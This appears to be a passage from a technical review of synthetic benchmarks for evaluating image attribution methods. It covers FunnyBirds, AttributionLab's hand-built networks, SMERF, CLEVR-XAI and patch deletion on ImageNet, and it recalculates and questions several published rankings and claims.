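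A made-up bird shows how much the choice can matter. One prototype matches the 20 pixels of the beak with a similarity of 6, and its box also covers the 25 pixels of the eyes. Another matches the 100 pixels of the wings with a similarity of 3. Both prototypes have a weight of 1, and each adds its highest similarity to the class score.

| Part | Boxes | Summed similarity maps | Spread contributions | Drop when removed |
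|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 120 | 120 | 6 | 6 |
| Wings | 300 | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| Eyes | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation with the drop | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | |

Every column uses the same network and prototypes. The boxes assign evidence from the beak to the eyes. The summed maps avoid that mistake but give the wings too much weight because they are large. Only the spread contributions match the drops. A low correctness score can therefore result from how an explanation is translated into part scores, even if the explanation contains the right information.

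### Newer methods

Later papers have tested many more explanations on FunnyBirds. The table compares some of them with BagNet. Each overall score except BagNet's is the plain average of the three columns before it.

| Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ProtoFM | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| ERIG (ViT-B) | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
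| ERIG (VGG16) | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| ERIG (ResNet-50) | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| ProtoViT | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| ConEx (ResNet-50) | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| PIP-Net | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

*Tell me why* gives ProtoFM an overall score of 0.92 and claims that it beats all 24 original pairings. But that average includes the network's accuracy and its independence from the background, which the original overall score leaves out. BagNet scores higher than ProtoFM under both formulas, with 0.90 against 0.88 under the original and 0.94 against 0.92 under the new one.

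The same paper tested three other prototype networks. PIP-Net scored 0 for contrastivity, lower than random maps would, and *Tell me why* concludes that PIP-Net's prototypes often miss the features that distinguish the classes. Ties may also contribute to the low score, because the protocol counts a tie as a failure. PIP-Net uses only about two prototypes per prediction, so its explanations for two wrong classes may both give a part no score.

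PIP-Net also got a perfect score for consistency, a separate measure of whether a prototype keeps marking the same type of part. ProtoViT had the opposite result, scoring 0 for consistency but well for correctness. However, about 504 prototypes contributed to its predictions, far too many for a person to examine. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) also uses the FunnyBirds part masks to measure consistency, and *ProtoQuant* (2026) compares another prototype network with competing methods on the original FunnyBirds dimensions.

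Integrated Gradients no longer scores highest among methods that do not need a special network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* introduced ERIG, which follows the same path from a baseline to the picture. At each step, it splits the change in output among the pixels using weights that grow with the squared gradient, and a temperature setting keeps a few extreme gradients from dominating. ERIG scored higher than Integrated Gradients on all three dimensions with all three original networks. The figures for Integrated Gradients match the published ones to two decimals, so they were probably copied rather than measured again.

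Other changes to Integrated Gradients made it worse. Blur Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients, which use different paths, both had a correctness of 0.44 on ResNet-50, below chance. SmoothGrad, a simpler method, had the highest correctness of the six methods in that comparison on VGG16 (0.71) and the transformer (0.78).

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) report in *ConEx* that their method, also called ConEx, had the best results of six methods on ResNet-50. They chose the other five by their performance in deletion and insertion tests on photographs, and did not include Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients has a published overall score of 0.81 on the same network, compared with 0.78 for ConEx, although ConEx has the better correctness score. Repeating a test can also change the scores by more than this gap. Elisha and colleagues measured a contrastivity of 0.68 for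 Grad-CAM on this network, while Hesse and colleagues had measured 0.78.

ConEx's correctness of 0.64 is surprisingly low, since the method measures nearly the same thing as single deletion. Elisha and colleagues supplied the five bird parts as its concepts, and ConEx locates each concept, blanks out that region and weights the concept by the resulting drop in the class probability. However, blanking leaves a hole where FunnyBirds would render the body, and a probability close to 1 may barely move when the logit falls. Either difference could change the order of the parts.

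A method that removed parts exactly as FunnyBirds does would get a perfect correctness score by definition. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), the paper behind DECAF, therefore uses the original part removals to check that its version of RISE works properly, but not for its main comparison on FunnyBirds. That comparison alters the pictures by inpainting and replacing textures, so a method has to predict the effect of changes that were not used to build its explanation.

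## Networks built by hand to follow a known rule

SMERF's bucket check tests a trained network's labels, and part removal in FunnyBirds tests how its output responds to five parts. Neither test shows how the network computes its output, which may still differ from the designed rule. In an extreme example, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on just two images, one per class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the second had round objects in both places. The network classified both images correctly. When the researchers showed it the objects separately, it classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central ones, which is no better than guessing. A mask based on the label rule would have included the central objects, which the network had learned to ignore.

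A network trained on two images can learn many shortcuts, and a bucket check would have caught this one. To remove any doubt about shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues design the images and set every weight of the network by hand in AttributionLab, which they presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and revised the following year.

### A network that counts colours

The main AttributionLab images have a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). A program adds four patches that don't overlap, each a different colour. About half the pixels inside each patch, chosen at random, keep the background colour. The label is the patch colour with the most pixels.

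An ordinary program could count the pixels, but it would have no layers or gradients, so it could not test methods such as Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues therefore build the counter from standard network parts. The first part checks whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

The result is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Two such checks identify a single number $N$:

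$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For $N = 127$, the input 127 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and the input 128 gives 1 − 1 = 0. Three of these units form a detector for one colour, such as the orange with red 255, green 127 and blue 0:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{255}(r) + I_{127}(g) + I_0(b) - 2\big)$$

For an orange pixel, the detector gives 3 − 2 = 1. If any of the three values is wrong, the sum is at most 2 and the detector gives 0. The network applies one detector per colour to every pixel, and convolutional layers add up the results block by block. The total for each colour is its logit, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

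The network counts every coloured pixel, so the answer key assigns 1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of the other three colours and 0 to the background.

This key is exact for the counts but not for the probabilities, so it depends on how relevance is defined even though every weight is known. If the four colours have 300, 290, 100 and 50 pixels, the first colour's probability is 0.99995. Removing 20 of its pixels brings that probability close to 0, while removing all 100 pixels of the third colour makes no measurable difference. The key still gives the second and third colours' pixels the same score of −1. This matters because Zhang and colleagues applied DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients to the probabilities.

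### Which methods failed

Zhang and colleagues score maps by precision and recall. Precision is the same as mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI, with signs ignored. Recall is the average score of the relevant pixels after the map is rescaled so that its largest value is 1. A method passes if the harmonic mean of the two, called $F_1$, is at least 0.5. Recall is sensitive to outliers. If one pixel's score is ten times as high as that of each of the other relevant pixels, recall falls to about 0.1 and the map fails, even if it marks no irrelevant pixels.

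| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | signs ignored | passes |
| DeepSHAP | positive or negative pixels scored separately | fails |
| LIME | patches from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | fails |
| LIME | patches from Quickshift | passes at 0.5, fails at 0.6 |
| LIME | patches from the Segment Anything Model | passes at 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, Occlusion | black baseline | fail |
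| Integrated Gradients, Occlusion | baseline in the background's grey | pass |
| Grad-CAM, IBA, ExPerturb | positive pixels only, blurred answer key | pass |

Occlusion covers one small square of the picture at a time and records the change in output. IBA limits the information that passes through an inner layer, and ExPerturb searches for a small region that preserves the output. IBA, ExPerturb and Grad-CAM give no negative scores, so they cannot show which pixels count against the winning colour.

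A second hand-built network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder when that count is divided by 30. LRP, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients were nearly perfect on this network, while Guided Backpropagation also marked black pixels inside the patches. The black background helps the first three methods, as it did in SMERF.

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built a classifier by hand from logical rules. Its units output values from 0 to 1. A unit for "A and B" adds its two inputs and subtracts 1, while a unit for "A or B" only adds them. In the ground-truth attributions, both inputs to an "and" get full credit, and the active inputs to an "or" split the credit.

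Guided Backpropagation had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.76 on pixels that counted towards the class, and SmoothGrad had 0.70 and 0.77. Their precision fell to 0.44 and 0.47, respectively, on pixels that counted against the class. These results and DeepSHAP's failure in AttributionLab suggest that finding relevant pixels is easier than telling whether they count for or against the class.

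*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), a successor presented in August 2026, adds hand-built vision transformers. It reports that some attribution maps highlight every copy of a pattern when only some copies affect the output. It also finds that attribution methods don't show when an image belongs to a class because something is missing, a limitation that was one possible reason for the failures in SMERF.

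### Colours the network was not built for

Zhang and colleagues imitate the effect of distribution shift by adding channels that switch on for any colour other than the targets and the background, and connecting them at random to the counting layers. A black pixel then disturbs the counts, although it looks almost the same as the dark grey background.

They used this network to examine three checks that overwrite pixels with black: deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N overwrites random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of those pixels' attribution scores. They ranked eight attribution methods by each check and compared each ranking with the ranking by $F_1$. The table gives their published rank correlations for this network and for one they describe as free of the effect, followed by a recalculation from the ranks in their appendix.

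| Check | Published, with effect | Published, without | Recalculated, with | Recalculated, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The $F_1$ ranking uses only the positive pixels for the first network but all relevant pixels for the second. This undermines the published comparison, which seems to show that unfamiliar colours make all three checks less reliable. Deletion ranked the eight methods identically on both networks, so the rise in its published figure from 0.47 to 0.61 cannot come from the network's behaviour.

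The recalculation uses the second network's $F_1$ ranking throughout, and only insertion changes much. The recalculated values also differ from the published ones for the second network, though both should use the same ranks. According to the appendix, the second network's colour detector still has the extra channels. Occlusion shows the effect more clearly, because it fails when it covers pixels with black and passes when it uses the background's grey.

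### Answer keys with a number for each object

The masks in CLEVR-XAI show where the relevant objects are but not how much each one matters. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, propose images whose label is an exact function of their contents:

$$F(I) = \sum_i w_i \, g(p_i, I)$$

Here $p_i$ is a type of object, $g(p_i, I)$ is a measurement such as the number of these objects in image $I$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that type. The weights are the ground truth for the attributions. In AIXI-Shape, one of the datasets, each image contains up to two circles, two squares and two crosses, with respective weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. One rule is linear in the counts, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and another replaces each scaled count $g$ with $\sin(\pi g/2)$.

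Take an image with two circles, one square and no crosses, so that the scaled counts are 1, 0.5 and 0. The linear label is 0.55 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.685. The table shows what happens when one object disappears:

| Rule | Label | Drop without one circle | Drop without the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.685 | 0.275 | 0.135 |
| Sine | 0.741 | 0.161 | 0.191 |

Under the linear rule, a circle matters about twice as much as the square, in line with their weights of 0.55 and 0.27. Under the sine rule, removing the square has the larger effect, because the second circle adds less than the first. The key still gives the circles twice the square's value. Shapley values would also rank each circle above the square, but by less than two to one (0.275 to 0.191). The weights describe the rule as a whole, not what each object contributes to a particular image.

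The first author later moved away from such keys. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) criticises image sets based on such functions for relying on global importance, and instead extends the part interventions of FunnyBirds to black-and-white images, tables and time series.

In the 2023 paper, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did check trained models. They trained a small convolutional network on each rule, with an accuracy above 0.93 in every case, and used LIME to estimate what each network relied on. Because each image had at most six objects, they could replace LIME's random selections with all 64 combinations of visible and hidden objects.

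They compared the LIME maps with their answer key using earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one map into the other. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst. The distance was 0.07 to 0.09 for the trained networks and 0.04 to 0.09 when they applied LIME directly to the rules. With the smallest number of combinations, it was 0.29 to 0.87.

This check depends on LIME, one of the methods that such a dataset is meant to test. That is less of a problem here, at least for the linear rule, because LIME with all 64 combinations comes close to measuring the network's response directly. The paper's more general claim, that a model that estimates the function correctly must also have learned the weights, has weaker support. It would follow if the network were right for all 27 possible sets of counts, because removing any object would then change the output by the correct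 amount, but an overall accuracy above 0.93 doesn't establish that the network is right for all 27.

### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

Some researchers still assume that the network follows the label rule. *XAI-Units* uses hand-built networks for its tables of numbers, but it scores maps for its image sets by how much of the attribution falls on the foreground object. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, from May 2026, makes the same assumption for its set of shapes on *Where's Waldo?* pictures. The set's six classes are circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or outlined. The paper is about class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM.

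The researchers argue that the background cannot reveal the class, because all six classes draw on the same backgrounds and the test backgrounds differ from those in training. They infer that the networks must be using the shape, since test accuracy is about 99%. The researchers conclude that they can "reasonably assume" that the regions the networks use match the mask.

The first part of this argument is sound, and it rules out the shortcut people worry about most in photographs. But the network may still use only part of the shape, or something just outside the mask. For example, it may tell an outlined circle from a filled one by the background visible inside the outline, which would count as an error if the mask covers only the drawn line.

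The paper scores maps by their cosine similarity to the mask, so a map can score low even if it marks exactly the pixels the network uses. If a shape has 100 pixels and the network uses only 10 of them, a map that marks only those 10 scores $10/\sqrt{10 \times 100} = 0.32$, while one that marks the whole shape scores 1.

The researchers then use the mask scores to judge other evaluation measures, so an error in the mask could also affect those conclusions. Their own measure, ARCC, correlated most highly with the mask scores. On FunnyBirds, where most of the score depends on removing parts, ARCC did about as well as ROAD, an improved deletion test. This makes ARCC's lead on the shapes less convincing.

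### What a failure on a hand-built network shows

A hand-built network removes the doubt about what the model relies on, but it may not resemble a trained one. Zhang and colleagues defend their approach by pointing to what attribution methods claim. Developers usually present a method as suitable for any network of a certain kind. If $M$ measures how faithful the maps of method $A$ are to network $f$, the claim is that

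$$M(A, f) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every network } f \text{ in the class } \mathcal{F}$$

where $\gamma$ is the required score. A single network below $\gamma$ refutes the claim, however unusual its weights are. Passing on one network proves nothing about the others, so Zhang and colleagues offer AttributionLab as a sanity check and not as a ranking.

*XAI-Units* compares its hand-built networks to software unit tests, which check one behaviour at a time. Because the weights are set by hand, a bad score can't be due to a network that learned something unexpected. The tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular library implements a method. Brandt and colleagues add that setting the weights is easier than designing training data that rules out every unwanted shortcut.

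The argument is valid, but it refutes only a claim about all networks in the class. Most users want to know whether a method works on trained networks. Zhang and colleagues built their networks from ordinary layers, and the one that computes remainders has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as ResNet-8, a small standard network. But they acknowledge that their model does not fully resemble a trained one.

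The colour detector probably responds much more abruptly than a network trained on photographs would. It counts a pixel with a green value of 127 but not one with 128, a difference nobody would see. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the grey background to the orange pixel, and the detector's output stays at 0 for more than 99% of that line. A method that struggles with this sudden jump may do well on networks that don't have one.

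A failure on a hand-built network therefore counts against a method on other networks only if there is reason to think they share its cause. There is good reason to think so for the black baseline, because Integrated Gradients also did much worse with it on the trained network in CLEVR-XAI. The case against DeepSHAP is weaker. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph where DeepSHAP, applied to a trained VGG16, gives opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, but nobody knows the correct signs for that network.

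*XAI-Units* includes trained counterparts to its hand-built networks, which allows a more direct test of whether a failure recurs after training. Researchers can also control the training itself. MATS, a research programme, lists work on SIIT, a method that trains transformers to follow a chosen internal computation and stops other parts of the network from affecting the output. The researchers describe the resulting networks as more realistic than those with constructed weights, but they used them to test methods for finding circuits inside a network, not attribution maps for images.

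## Do the findings hold across test sets and on photographs?

People use attribution maps on photographs and medical scans, so results from designed scenes are useful to them only if the results also hold for such images. At a minimum, the same methods should do well across the designed test sets.

### Three test sets, three rankings

The table compares five methods on CLEVR-XAI, SMERF and FunnyBirds. In the SMERF column, a method passes if more than half of its score falls on the right objects on average.

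| Method | CLEVR-XAI | SMERF, simple rules | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | first | passes | second-highest score, in a version for transformers |
| Integrated Gradients | third | passes | highest average of the methods that work on any network |
| Input×Gradient | middle | passes | lowest average of those methods |
| Guided Backpropagation | middle, close to Integrated Gradients on complex questions | fails | not tested |
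| Grad-CAM | last | passes | level with Integrated Gradients on VGG16, lower on the other two networks |

LRP and Integrated Gradients do fairly well on all three test sets, but the results for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation depend heavily on the set. The sets differ in their objects, networks and measures all at once, so the table alone doesn't show why.

The best-supported explanation for the gap between Grad-CAM's results on CLEVR-XAI and SMERF is the size of the objects relative to its grid cells, since its CLEVR-XAI score rose when Arras and colleagues kept only large targets. The network also matters, because Grad-CAM's FunnyBirds score varies a lot between networks on the same birds and measures. How much each cause contributes to the gap is a guess.

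The way colour channels are combined may explain why Guided Backpropagation's results differ between the two test sets. Mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI and AFL in SMERF are the same quantity, but Arras and colleagues generally squared the scores first, while Kim and colleagues did not tune the methods. If each of the large box's 100 pixels in a SMERF image scores 4 and each of the other 3,996 pixels scores 0.1, the box has 50% of the total before squaring and 98% after. A method that spreads weak scores over the background, as Guided Backpropagation does, could therefore fail one test and do respectably on the other with the same map. This explanation is untested, but squaring the scores of the SMERF maps would check it.

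The problem also occurs outside designed scenes. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert et al. (2024) compared many methods and measures on several image datasets. They found that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold on another, and that different measures seem to capture different properties of an attribution map.

### Shapes in a baseball stadium

Two groups tested realism directly by putting photographs behind their designed objects, and they came to different conclusions.

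Kim and colleagues kept SMERF's letter and boxes but replaced the black background with pictures of baseball stadiums from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. They trained new networks for all seven rules. Accuracy was 0.98 or 0.99 for five rules and 0.93 for Complex-FR and Complex-CR3. The methods' scores in their worst buckets were lower overall than on black backgrounds, and every method scored far below 0.5 even with the simple rules. The complex rules again gave lower scores than the simple ones. Backgrounds of random noise also lowered the scores, but by less.

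Part of the decline for the two rules with an accuracy of 0.93 could come from networks that did not follow the rule, but this cannot explain the decline for the simple rules, where accuracy was 0.99.

Some of the decline comes from the measure, because even weak scores add up over such a large background. Input×Gradient and similar methods also lose the advantage that a black background gives them. They lose it with random noise too, so the larger drop with photographs must have another cause. That cause may be the edges and bright patches in stadium pictures, which resemble the boxes, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other possible causes.

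### Textured birds

Hesse and colleagues tried real background images and textured body parts while developing FunnyBirds. They write that the networks learned to ignore these "distractions" and that the analysis was "largely unaffected", so they left both out for simplicity. They give no scores to support this, so it is weaker evidence than the SMERF experiment.

Still, both findings could be correct, because most of the FunnyBirds score doesn't depend on how much attribution lies on the background. Single deletion, for example, compares only the five bird parts with one another. Suppose a map gives these parts 98 points in total and the background none. If a photographic background then receives 400 points and the parts keep theirs, the single deletion score stays the same. But the bird's share of the map falls from 100% to about 20%, which SMERF would count as a severe failure. FunnyBirds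 has masks for every part, so researchers could settle the question by computing this share on both versions of the birds.

The networks may also have contributed, because Hesse and colleagues started from ones that had already learned to deal with cluttered scenes by training on ImageNet photographs. And the standard FunnyBirds pictures contain random background objects, so adding photographs changed them less than it changed SMERF's black squares.

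### When the background helps the network

Attribution on a background can be correct, because a network can use pixels that carry no information about the label to remove noise from other pixels. Statisticians call such inputs suppressor variables. For example, suppose one pixel contains a signal plus noise, $s + n$, and its neighbour contains only the noise, $n$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $s$. A network that does this relies on both pixels, although only the first is related to the label.

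*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses two test sets built around this problem. XAI-TRIS has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing a shape made of four squares that depends on the class, with background noise elsewhere. The other set has greyscale MRI images of 128 by 128 pixels with artificial lesions. It balances control and realism, because the designers know where the lesion is but the surrounding anatomy varies. FunnyNodules, by contrast, draws the whole image from abstract shapes.

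In both sets, the mask covers only the shape or lesion, so any score on a suppressor counts as a false positive. That is reasonable if the map should show where the information about the label lies, but if it should show what the model relies on, a score on the suppressor is correct. SMERF's stadium backgrounds raise the same problem. On a black background, any bright pixel belongs to an object, but in a stadium, a network may have to compare a white box with its surroundings to tell it from a white sign. A map that marks those surroundings would then be correct but penalized.

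### Deleting patches from photographs

Pasting shapes onto photographs doesn't make the shapes more realistic. In their 2024 NeurIPS paper, Hesse and colleagues instead used ordinary photographs from ImageNet. They applied the main idea of FunnyBirds, which is to train the network on the same kind of deletion that the test uses.

A photograph has no separately rendered parts, so they divide it into a grid of 4 by 4 patches. They blank out one patch at a time and record how far the network's logit for the correct class falls. They also add up the attribution map's scores within each patch. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the rank correlation between these two lists of 16 numbers, averaged over all test pictures:

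$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big(\langle A_{n,m}\rangle,\ \langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{-m})\rangle\big)$$

Here $A_{n,m}$ is the map's total for patch $m$ of picture $n$, $x_n^{-m}$ is the picture without that patch, $f$ is the logit and $r$ is Spearman's correlation over the 16 patches. The score is 1 if the map always ranks the patches correctly and about 0 if it ranks them at random.

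To avoid distribution shift, Hesse and colleagues take a network that already classifies ImageNet and train it for 30 more epochs, blanking one random patch in half of the pictures. The training therefore includes both kinds of picture that the test compares, whole ones and ones missing a patch. Because the patch's position is random, its shape and place give no information about the class. As in FunnyBirds, a single network is enough to compare all the methods.

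Judging by their outputs, the networks changed only a little with the extra training. ResNet-50's accuracy went from 76.1% to 76.9%. With the most damaging patch removed from each picture, the original network scored 41.9% and the retrained one 54.0%. The probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the two versions, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and the original VGG-16. However, two networks can give similar probabilities for whole pictures and still depend on different patches, so this is only indirect evidence that the two versions rely on similar patches.

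The ranking of methods was also stable. Retraining with other random seeds gave rank correlations of at least 0.996 with the original ranking. Filling the patches with random values gave a correlation of 0.99, and filling them with a blurred picture gave 0.96. The choice of fill matters much more for ordinary deletion scores, perhaps because the network was not trained on filled patches in that case.

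### What patches cannot show

A patch can contain half a dog's ear, some grass and a piece of fence. The score shows whether a map ranks the patch correctly, but not whether the ear or the grass made it important. With a finer grid of 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together for a useful comparison.

Hesse and colleagues point out that cutting along an object's outline could reveal the class through the shape of the hole, the same leak that ROAD exposed. The hole can't be filled as it is in FunnyBirds, because a photograph doesn't show what is behind the object.

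Redundancy is already a problem for single deletion in FunnyBirds, and it is probably a bigger one here. If a dog fills eight patches, blanking any one of them may have little effect because the other seven may be enough to recognise it.

IDSDS also measures only one of the three FunnyBirds dimensions, correctness. It can't measure the other two because nobody knows which patches of a photograph are sufficient to identify its class, and no rule determines which patches two classes share.

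### Results on ImageNet

The study covers 23 methods, many of them variants of one another. The table compares the results for some of them with their results on FunnyBirds. FunnyBirds rescales its correctness score to run from 0 to 1, so the table converts it back to a rank correlation. BagNet and the B-cos network have built-in explanations, and the other rows use ResNet-50.

| Method | FunnyBirds, 5 parts | ImageNet, 16 patches |
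|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| B-cos network | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.05 |

The main conclusions from the birds hold on photographs. Networks built to be interpretable do best, with BagNet far ahead. Methods that work on any network do poorly, and the best of them has a correlation of only 0.26.

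BagNet's result needs some caution. The extra training raised its accuracy from 64.2% to 68.4%, the largest change for any network, so the score is for a noticeably different model. The test also suits BagNet even better than FunnyBirds does, because blanking a patch removes most of the evidence from that area without revealing a rendered body that could add evidence.

Integrated Gradients works better with a baseline of zeros on FunnyBirds, but with a baseline of random values on ImageNet photographs, so a user who chose the baseline on FunnyBirds would have chosen the worse one for ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues find this difference surprising because their test fills the deleted patches with zeros.

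Grad-CAM, the weakest method on CLEVR-XAI, is close to the top here. Object size is again a plausible reason. In a standard 224 by 224 pixel image, one patch covers about three cells of ResNet-50's final grid, so a coarse map can still tell patches apart. Hesse and colleagues varied the number of patches and found that coarse methods did slightly better with fewer, larger ones, which supports this explanation.

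The ranking of the networks is only partly the same in the two studies. In both, attribution methods do better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. On photographs, they do worse on the transformer ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, but on the birds, four of the five methods tested on both networks had higher correctness on the transformer.

Hesse and colleagues also used ImageNet to examine design choices that FunnyBirds had barely covered. Maps were less correct for deeper networks, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, and mostly less correct for a wider one. Removing batch normalisation layers and bias terms made maps more correct. Across the networks, higher accuracy tended to go with less correct maps. In FunnyBirds, Integrated Gradients also had slightly higher correctness, by 0.01, on a network without bias terms.

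### The measure matters more than the pictures

Hesse and colleagues list scores for 19 methods applied to ResNet-50 on both FunnyBirds and ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two lists, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.67, which gives a rough estimate of how much realism changes the ranking.

The paper also reports the same methods' scores on an ordinary deletion test. That test's ranking correlates at only about 0.37 with the IDSDS ranking, although both use ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. So changing the measure altered the ranking more than changing from photographs to cartoon birds did.

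Both numbers are approximate. The 19 methods are not independent, because they include several variants of Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. Many of the FunnyBirds scores are also nearly tied, with seven methods between 0.549 and 0.562. When Hesse and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, the single deletion score for Integrated Gradients changed by 0.022. Such random changes would lower the correlation of 0.67, so the true agreement may be higher.

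The effect of the measure is clearest when the signs of the scores are ignored. This lowers the IDSDS of Integrated Gradients from 0.196 to 0.111 but raises its score on the ordinary deletion test from 0.162 to 0.264. To find out why, Hesse and colleagues computed a new map after every deletion step, instead of reusing the map of the original picture as the usual test does. The versions with signs then scored best. They suggest that signs matter more when only a little of the picture is missing, and that the size of the scores matters more when almost all of it is.

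Designed scenes can also help identify unreliable measures for photographs. Average Drop, a common measure, multiplies the picture by the attribution map and records how far the class probability falls. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* compared it with other measures by scoring ten attribution methods on four networks, using FunnyBirds and the paper's own set of shapes on *Where's Waldo?* pictures. On both sets, Average Drop had the lowest correlation of all the measures with the score from the known answer.

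The same weakness appeared on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, for which no correct answer is known. A map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two is useless as an explanation, but its Average Drop was about as good as that of real methods, probably because such a map only dims the picture and the network can still classify it. The map scored low on ROAD, the improved deletion test.

### Is a synthetic score an upper bound?

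Kim and colleagues conclude from the stadium experiment that SMERF can "roughly provide an optimistic upper bound" on a method's performance in more complicated real scenes. If this is right, a method that fails on white boxes is unlikely to work on photographs, and developers can reject it without further tests.

The experiment supports the claim for SMERF's own measure and for one kind of realism, a busier background. The objects were still flat white shapes, and the rules and masks stayed the same. Objects in an ordinary photograph have texture, shading and parts that hide one another, and the experiment doesn't show how those would affect the scores.

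The other results do not fit a general upper bound. Of the 19 methods that FunnyBirds and IDSDS share, 14 have a higher rank correlation on photographs than on the birds. This may be because the tasks differ. Many of the 16 patches in a photograph show only background, and telling background from object is easier than ranking five parts of the same bird. But if the upper bound depends on the task, users cannot rely on it to predict results on a new task.

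Grad-CAM is the clearest counterexample. A developer who took its poor result on CLEVR-XAI as the best it could do would have rejected it, but on ImageNet only one of the other methods for standard networks clearly beat it. Its coarseness hurt it on CLEVR-XAI, and the ImageNet test, with its sixteen large patches, hardly tests for that. Before applying a bad synthetic result to photographs, a user therefore needs to know what caused it and whether the same cause affects the photographs.
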